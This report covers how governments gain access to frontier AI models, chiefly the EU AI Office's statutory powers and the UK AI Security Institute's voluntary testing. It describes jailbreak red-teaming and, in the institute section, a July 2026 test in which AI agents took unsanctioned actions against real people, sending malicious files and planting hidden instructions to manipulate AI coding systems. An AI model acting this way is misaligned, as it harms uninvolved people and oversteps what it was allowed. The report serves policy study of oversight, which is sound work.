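# Legal powers to access AI models and their effect on cooperation between countries

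## What access to a model means and what law has to do with it

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep them on their own servers, so outsiders depend on the company for access if they want to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a power company's network. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test these models. A few of these bodies can legally require a developer to give them access. The rest can test a model only if its developer agrees.

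In the EU, this work is done by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), its enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, tests leading models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST and known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. Japan's AI Safety Institute works on designing and running evaluations. In Singapore, the Digital Trust Centre, a research body founded in 2022, took on the role of an institute. South Korea has an institute and a framework act on AI that sets duties for developers. All of these bodies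 belong to the International Network, a group of institutes founded in 2024. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for the think tank CEPA, adds that China, Germany, Brazil and Israel have since founded their own institutes.

### Why governments do not rely on developers' reports

Developers test their own models and publish selected results, usually in a document called a system card. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain that outsiders can do little with these reports, which often omit the test method and give readers no way to know whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Even when a company brings in outside testers, it has a large say in when they start, what they examine and what they may publish. Letting firms check their own work has led to some bad outcomes in other industries, and Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's self-certification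 of the 737 MAX as an example.

The law in most places does not change this arrangement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of its twenty jurisdictions, and finds that the party being evaluated usually does the evaluation itself. Only two binding provisions on evaluation apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework act.

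Governments also know things that developers do not. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows which questions are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. According to Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave it a list of risks at a classification level low enough to share, and Anthropic's staff turned the list into an automatic filter for worrying questions. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI website, says that only government bodies with the authority to handle sensitive information can carry out some evaluations that involve national security.

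There is some evidence that government testing is useful. CEPA reports that the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. CEPA's wording about weapons is probably too strong, since getting past a safeguard gives a user answers, and developing a weapon takes more than that. Still, the vulnerabilities existed, and OpenAI's own testing had left them unfixed.

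Brundage and colleagues would still leave most of the work to private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that a state that did all the auditing itself would concentrate a lot of power in one place. This seems right for routine checks, but the case is weaker for tests that need classified knowledge. Private auditing also does little for the many foreign governments that, according to CEPA, would rather not depend on either the companies' claims or Washington's classified assessments.

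### From prompts to server rooms

Researchers usually classify access with labels from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call access black-box when a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, grey-box when the tester sees some of the model's inner workings, and white-box when the tester sees all of them. They add "outside-the-box" access for documents, code and data about how the developer built the model. Researchers don't always apply these labels the same way, so it is safer to ask exactly what a tester can reach. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data, as white-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box.

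The shallowest level of access is prompting through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and get text back. A tester can use it to run standard sets of questions and to try by hand to get around the model's safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum that an informative audit needs, because the tester sees how the real system behaves and the developer risks less than with deeper access. Both points are correct, but testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which prompting was unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

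A refusal is also hard to interpret. A model that will not explain how to make a nerve agent may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse. To let testers measure the capability itself, developers can hand over a version with safeguards removed, either a "helpful-only" model that never went through the refusal training or the normal model with its surrounding filters switched off. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes models with every degree of protection from none to full. Testers could work out an attack on the bare model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

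Fine-tuning goes further because the tester changes the model. Safety training can suppress a capability that returns after a little retraining on the right examples, so testing with fine-tuning gives a better upper bound on what the model could do if misused. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that customers can modify, either because the developer has published the weights or because it sells fine-tuning as a service.

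Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A tester who can read the raw version has a better chance of telling real inability from a refusal or a deliberately poor performance. Log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, help testers measure rare failures. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous reply once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who samples 1,000 replies has about a 99% chance of never seeing it, but a tester with the log-probabilities can compute the chance of that reply directly. Service logs record the prompts, outputs and tool calls of a model in use, and are most useful for reconstructing an incident.

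The weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up the model itself. Full access to them lets a tester compute which change to an input will push the model towards a forbidden answer, while a tester with only an API has to guess. It also allows interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model as it works. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) emphasises interpretability because a model may behave differently in different settings, while inspecting its internals could reveal a harmful capability regardless of the setting. The weights need not leave the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which testers run whatever analysis they like but cannot copy the model.

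Weights alone reveal little about how the developer made them. A tester also needs source code, training data and internal documents to trace a fault to a decision made during development, or to check whether the company's own tests were any good. Access to the hosting infrastructure, the machines that run the model, could help with questions that can't be answered by talking to the model, such as how well the company guards the weights against theft. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to APIs, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, among other things, and ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

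Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a tester with gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) might in extreme cases recover some of the weights. They think on-site work, restricted interfaces and accounts that expire can contain most of the danger. Testers also have little time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show how they meet their AI Act duties, twenty business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Testers with so little time tend to find only the obvious problems. Most outside evaluators had less access than the institute did. According to Brundage and colleagues, at the end of 2025 most had the same access as any member of the public.

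### Ordering access and asking for it

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the standard case of black-box access, because deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. One way to get that cooperation is a statutory access power, which is a legal right, backed by penalties, to make a developer open its model to a public authority. *Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, contains such a power, with fines for a developer that fails to provide access. The alternative is a voluntary access agreement, under which a developer lets a public body test a model but may decline to do so. The US AI Safety Institute signed two early agreements of this kind in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access before and after release, according to Campus Technology's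 *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

A body's powers mostly depend on what type of body it is. A regulator such as the AI Office enforces rules and can punish those who break them. An AI institute is a public body that tests advanced models, usually without the power to regulate. CEPA notes that the institute in London cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank brief, found that the AI Office was the only member of the network with regulatory powers, and warned that the office might struggle to win companies' trust while policing them.

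A regulator can also get access when a developer offers it. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, although the UK institute had already tested it. The episode shows that a body without legal powers, such as the UK institute, can get access first. It is poor evidence of what a formal order would achieve, because the AI Office could not yet enforce anything in May.

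Agreements can also provide deep access. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. Companies presumably agree partly because an institute's findings help them fix their defences and cannot lead to a fine. The drawback is that a company can refuse, as became clear in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before release while granting access to similar American organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that a later review can still find problems, but the institute misses the period before launch when the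 company can change the safeguards.

### Three legal questions

Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Decoder states that Europe has no frontier AI companies. Even if some European companies are counted as frontier developers, authorities in Brussels, London, Tokyo or Seoul depend heavily on models built under another state's laws. Whether one country's test helps another then depends on three questions.

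1. Can the authority compel the developer? This depends on the authority's own law. Without a statutory access power, the developer decides.
2. May the developer lawfully comply, given its home state's rules? The home government may apply an export control, for instance, which forbids a company to send a technology abroad, or to give it to foreign nationals, without a licence.
3. May the authority pass on what it learns? Test results can contain trade secrets or the makings of an attack. An institute may also have a national-security mandate, an instruction to serve its own state's security first. The OECD website's post listed confidentiality and clashing mandates among the obstacles to cooperation as early as 2024.

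In an invented case, a company in Country A has built a new model. The institute in Country B wants to know whether the model can take over the control software of water-treatment plants, and needs the version without safeguards to find out. Country C runs the same software in its own plants and has no testers.

If B's institute has no power to compel access and the company declines, nobody runs the test. If B has the power but A's government refuses an export licence, the company must break one country's law or the other's. It will most likely obey its home government, so B may collect a fine but won't have a test result. If the company does hand over the model and the test shows that the attack works, B's secrecy rules may forbid its institute from telling anyone abroad. In each case, the engineers in Country C hear nothing and leave their software unchanged.

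The company in Country A can make up for B's missing power by agreeing to the test, but it cannot grant itself an export licence or release B's institute from the secrecy rules of B's government.

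## The EU AI Office's power to demand access

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. The AI Act sets them out in Article 91 (requests for information), Article 92 (evaluations and access to the model), Article 93 (corrective measures) and Article 101 (fines). Formally the powers belong to the European Commission, which must entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can't use these powers themselves, but they can ask the Commission to use them.

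The duties that these powers enforce took effect a year earlier, on 2 August 2025. Since then, providers (the Act's term for companies that develop a model and place it on the market under their own name) have had to document their models. Providers of the most capable models have also had to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to matter for the EU as a whole. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could ask a provider about these duties but could not punish it for refusing to answer.

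### Talks and formal requests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, so most cases will probably begin with them. The Commission expects to hold at least as many of these after August 2026 as before, and to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the office may open, but does not have to, before it requests information, access or corrective measures. Before an access request, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risks. Article 101 sets no fine for declining to talk, so a provider can take part in the dialogue and reveal little.

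A request for information makes the same questions binding. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must already keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. The request must include its legal basis and purpose, a list of the information required, a deadline and a warning of fines for wrong or incomplete answers. Lawyers may reply for a company, but the company stays responsible for what they send. The scientific panel, independent experts who advise the office, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own tasks. The office sent its first requests in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

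The office has separate powers over some AI systems, meaning products built on a model, such as a chatbot. According to Mondaq, it can send the company a "simple" request for these products, which the company may ignore but may not answer falsely. Model providers, by contrast, can be fined for failing to comply with an Article 91 request.

The office can use an information request to obtain a test method that the developer left out of its system card, but it would still learn only about tests that the developer designed and ran. The office has to test the model to find something the developer did not look for.

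### When the office may test a model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. The evaluation must serve one of the two purposes in Article 92.

The office may evaluate any general-purpose AI model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so a compliance check has to start with documents. The office may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 92 does not require it to request information before such an investigation.

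Article 92 allows the office to investigate risks "in particular" after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must describe the facts and give its reasons. The words "in particular" mean that the office can also act on a security incident, a newspaper report or its own suspicion. Christoph describes the office's powers more narrowly, as a sequence in which evaluation follows either insufficient information or an alert.

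The AI Office could save weeks by requesting access without first sending the company a questionnaire and waiting for the reply. If it learned that a model already on sale can take over industrial control software, it could consult the Board and request access within a week. Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board, so the speed would depend partly on the member states.

Both purposes are European, and the Commission has to state its purpose and reasons in every access request. The office could not demand access just because an institute in another country wanted to know whether a model could attack that country's water-treatment plants. It could run the same test for its own purposes if European plants use the same software, which is quite likely. Whether it could then send the result abroad depends on the confidentiality rules in Article 78.

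### What an access decision can cover

Article 92 gives little technical detail. It mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. The details are in the European Commission's implementing regulation of 20 July 2026, which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

Under this regulation, the Commission requests access by a formal decision, which must specify the components it wants to access, the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The decision may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before each reply) and throughput (how much work the connection can handle). These standards matter because a test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack may take thousands of runs, and a provider could spoil the test without refusing access by supplying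 a very slow connection.

The decision may give testers access to the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, and let them inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. This access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. A company would struggle to argue that some form of access is impossible when its engineers use it every day.

A provider could more easily argue that the office doesn't need what it asks for, because access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Testers don't obviously need the weights to check whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous question. They have a much stronger case for needing them if they want to fine-tune the model to see what it still knows. An access decision will be harder to challenge if the office explains which component each test requires instead of asking for everything.

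The regulation does not mention versions of a model without safeguards, but it forbids technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Filters around the model seem to fall under that rule. A "helpful-only" version has different weights from the product on sale, so it is a different case. If the company's staff use such a version, the Commission can cite the rule on employee access. If none exists, the regulation does not clearly oblige the company to train one, though testers with the weights could try to remove the refusals themselves.

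The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that can read the test prompts could train its next model to pass the same tests. The prompts might also contain information that a government wants to keep secret, such as the steps of a particular attack. But logs also help providers detect break-ins, and a provider would have a harder time noticing if someone stole a tester's password while logging was off. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 a Politico journalist asked the Commission how it would protect any access it received, and its spokesman promised the necessary precautions without describing them.

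### Who may test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procedure under the EU's financial rules. To judge whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and money. It must also consider contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous twelve months.

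This last rule will be awkward to apply, because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned by working with the developers. The regulation requires the Commission to take contracts with developers into account, but it can still appoint an expert who has them. Applying the rule strictly would rule out many of the most experienced testers, while applying it loosely would invite complaints that companies are paying their own examiners. The Commission has been taking advice on the problem, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the subject.

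Experts must promise to keep what they learn confidential and to maintain proper security throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. A provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can end the appointment because of the objection only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

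### Measures that the Commission can request

If an evaluation finds something serious, *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, or take measures to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a provider that fails to comply with these requests.

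A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often end investigations by promising to change their behaviour. An AI developer might promise better safeguards against misuse in biology, for example. The quality of the deal would depend on how much the office knew about the model when it agreed.

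One of the Commission's powers under Article 93 also depends on access. The Commission may request measures against a systemic risk where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider refuses access to the model, the office may have no evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission then could not request better safeguards but could still request the model's withdrawal, for which Article 93 does not require an evaluation. Withdrawal is much more drastic, and the Commission would have to show that it was necessary and appropriate without having tested the model.

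In emergencies, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it has opened proceedings for a fine. The Commission needs a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act and an urgent reason, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety. A refusal to give access could count as the breach, but it would not show a risk of serious damage. The Commission would need other evidence of that risk, and a test result from another country's institute might be the best available.

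A provider might challenge interim measures by arguing that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Act required the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and an order to keep a product off the market seems to go beyond both. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court will have to choose between them if the Commission ever issues such an order.

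### The size of a fine

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the calculation is:

- 3% of €10 billion is €300 million.
- €300 million is more than €15 million, so the maximum is €300 million.

The fixed amount matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A small developer with a turnover of €20 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover. Under Article 99, which governs fines for other breaches of the Act, fines for small companies are capped at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep every fine proportionate.

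Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for refusing access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would reduce the example to €100 million. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets a single ceiling of 3% or €15 million for all the breaches it lists, including failure to give access for an evaluation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows the lower figures in Article 99, where they apply to companies that give misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products. Christoph probably took them from there.

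Even the correct maximum is lower than the 6% that the EU can impose on large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Christoph still puts it at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. For a fast-growing company, however, the preceding year's turnover can be a poor guide to what it can afford. If a developer's turnover rises from €10 billion last year to €30 billion this year, a €300 million fine is 1% of its current turnover.

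The Commission also has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy when a company refuses outright. A company that says its home government forbids it to hand over the model would still be withholding access knowingly, but it could ask for a lower fine, because the Commission considers the gravity of the breach and the principle of proportionality when it sets the amount.

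Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. A draft from March 2026 had allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The provider can also ask for access to the Commission's file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These procedures are normal for a penalty of this size, but the case may well continue after the provider has stopped selling the model that the office wanted to test.

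Access to the file could also discourage foreign institutes from helping. Anyone who volunteers documents for a fining case accepts that the Commission may show them to the provider's side, with business secrets removed or under strict terms of secrecy. Confidential information that comes from "competent authorities" is exempt, but an AI institute without regulatory powers might not count as one. The Commission may disclose even exempt material if it needs it to prove a breach. An institute that tests models by agreement with a developer would have to consider how that developer would react to seeing the institute's findings in a case against it.

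### Which models the power reaches

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free.

A limited release is harder to classify. Anthropic, for instance, first gave its Mythos model only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The definition has no minimum number of customers, so one business customer in the EU would seem to be enough to put a model on the EU market. If all the customers were American, the model would not be on that market, however dangerous it might be to European computer networks.

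The Act also does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants pre-release testing. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act gives this weak support at best. Providers must still notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess its risks during development. The office can ask after the launch how they assessed those risks, but an order to open a model that nobody outside the company has used yet would be much easier to challenge.

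The AI Office's legal power is therefore weakest in the weeks before a model launches. To be confident of getting access then, the office would have to ask developers for it, as the UK institute does.

A developer may keep its best model for its own staff, perhaps to help build the next one, and never release it to customers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act applies to such models. He notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. His main argument for applying the Act is that its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use in the EU. Under that definition, a company whose staff in Dublin use an internal system might already have put it into service.

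This argument works better for AI systems than for the models inside them. The Act applies to providers who put systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Articles 91 to 93 concern models, so the AI Office would need a broad reading of "placing on the market" that includes internal use, which Pistillo also discusses. That reading would be hard to justify for a model that only engineers in California use. The office would have a better case if the company also used the model to run a service for European customers, because they would be getting the results of the model's work even if they could not access the model itself.

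A separate exclusion covers AI models that a developer builds and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The words "sole purpose" make it narrow, so a company could not sell a chatbot and then refuse access because its scientists also use the underlying model. The exclusion could matter a great deal for an internal model used only for AI research, especially if courts accept commercial product development as scientific research. Pistillo would exclude such models from the Act but apply it to other internal uses. This reconciles the provisions neatly, but it may exclude some of the models that governments most want to test.

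The Act also leaves national security to the member states, and it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It therefore exempts a targeting system built only for an army, but covers a general-purpose model that the public can use, even if a defence ministry also buys a licence. A foreign developer would still have to give the AI Office access to a commercial model that its own government had declared a security matter.

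### Staff

Testing a model with full access requires people who can plan the experiments, run them and explain the results in a form that will stand up in court. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and the pool of outside experts as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

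The office's workload grew in July 2026, when amendments to the Act made the office responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A single team may now have to deal with both a chatbot that fails to identify itself as a machine and a model that can write malware. The European Commission says it has built the structures and skills it needs to use its powers. That may be true for requests for information, which mostly require lawyers and people who can read technical documents, but a small unit would find it much harder to test several models in depth at once.

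The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how the AI Office's first years of enforcement might go. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and other cases followed. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made companies take the rules more seriously. The team handling the cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of competition cases to learn from.

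### What happens if a provider refuses

The AI Act requires a provider to give access to its model, and the Commission can punish a refusal, but a determined company can still withhold it. The articles on models give officials no power to enter a building and copy the weights, and in many cases the building would be in the United States anyway.

The rules for AI systems are tougher. Where the office supervises a system, it can order an inspection of business premises in the EU, with a judge's approval where national law requires it. It can also impose periodic penalty payments, which add up until the company complies. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the cap is 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. At that rate, the payments would take a little over seven months to reach the €300 million that the Commission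 could impose as a single fine for refusing access to a model.

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in a sentence about how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its time limits, but neither text clearly authorises the Commission to impose them on a model provider. The Commission could presumably adopt a new access decision after a refusal and fine the company again for a second refusal. But each fine would need new preliminary findings, a new period for replies and possibly another court case.

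The office might try to use its stronger powers over AI systems to get access to the models inside them. When a developer sells a chatbot built on its own model, the office can order access to the chatbot and an explanation of how it works. But the rules for systems cover matters such as labelling and prohibited uses, and a court might doubt that officials need the model's weights to enforce them, for example to check whether a chatbot tells people it is a machine.

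The strongest pressure on a provider is probably the threat of losing the European market. Suppose the company with a turnover of €10 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU. Leaving would cost it €2 billion in sales a year, almost seven times the maximum fine. Most companies would rather negotiate over the details of access than risk that. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the EU, because European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it. The Commission would need to be confident that the risk from the model, or the principle at stake, justified the disruption.

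It would also have to expect conflict with the US government. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Researchers and campaign groups have urged the Commission to use its AI powers early anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She has a point, since a company that has seen no penalties will take the next access request less seriously. However, losing a weak first case in court would do more damage than waiting.

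Collecting a fine from a company outside the EU is a separate problem. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce its fines in the member states through national civil procedure. The implementing regulation gives it five years to collect, and member states are expected to help at its request. This works if the company has bank accounts, offices or other property in the EU. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU, who has to answer requests on its behalf, but Article 101 provides for fines on providers and does not mention their representatives.

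The regulation has no procedure for collecting fines abroad. Courts in the United States and elsewhere have traditionally declined to collect penalties for foreign governments, so the Commission could not count on an American judge to seize a developer's money. This hardly matters for Google or Microsoft, because they have large businesses in Europe. A smaller developer that sells access over the internet and keeps no property in the EU could leave the fine unpaid. The Commission could still try to claim money that European customers owed the company, or have its model taken off the market.

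## The UK AI Security Institute's access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute cannot fine a developer or order it to give access to a model. It has no statutory power and developers deal with it voluntarily, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published in September 2026. The institute still tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, almost four months before the EU's AI Office had enforcement powers.

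### A research body inside government

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website, which carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its work without asking Parliament. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

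The institute studies how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, under the remit in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It does not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and it also works with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle said the work itself would not change, and the institute had indeed been tracking cyber capabilities since 2023.

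By March 2025 the institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). By October the institute had evaluated over 30, according to a ministerial answer (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

CEPA reports that the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. Most of the terms are unpublished, so outsiders don't know how much notice a developer must give, which version of a model it must supply, or whether it can ask for changes to a report. This is hard to reconcile with the UK government's promise of "publicly accountable evaluations" in the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. MPs have also had trouble questioning the institute. The chair of a House of Commons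 committee complained in a letter to its director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet.

### What the institute has tested

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the general public, fearing that people would use it to find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

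The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. In an attack simulation, it has to take over a whole imitation network through a long series of steps. Mythos Preview continued the steady improvement of earlier models on the capture-the-flag challenges and did much better than those models on the attack simulations.

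The institute estimates that one simulation, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, would take human experts around 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute set a limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that point, so an attacker with more money might do better. However, the institute could not say with certainty whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

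In May the institute tested a newer version of Claude Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed "The Last Ones" three times, but with so few attempts the increase could easily be luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that simulation before.

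In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a single hacking challenge 122 times, on seven models. The models had access to the live internet, and the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block misuse) were switched off. The institute found that in 10 of the runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

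Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that both of Sol's actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. If the institute divided the 122 runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 overstepped in roughly half of its runs. The agents' actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

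A developer that lets a tester remove its filters relies on the tester to prevent harm, and in July the institute did not fully do so. Making access compulsory would not solve this problem. Any law that gives testers this much freedom also needs rules about how they use it, such as the security checks the Commission must make on its outside experts.

The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro. The statement did not include any results or the institute's level of access.

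The developers gave the institute early versions of their models, plenty of running time and, for the July runs, models without their filters, which is more access than any customer gets. But the institute could have run the Mythos evaluations and the July challenge through an API, so they don't show that developers will voluntarily give a tester the model weights, which the Commission can demand by law.

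### The argument for voluntary access

Supporters of the present arrangement point out that most other governments have less access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that officials from eight European national cybersecurity agencies had spoken to Politico about Mythos by the time the institute published its results on the model in April. Only Germany's agency had confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

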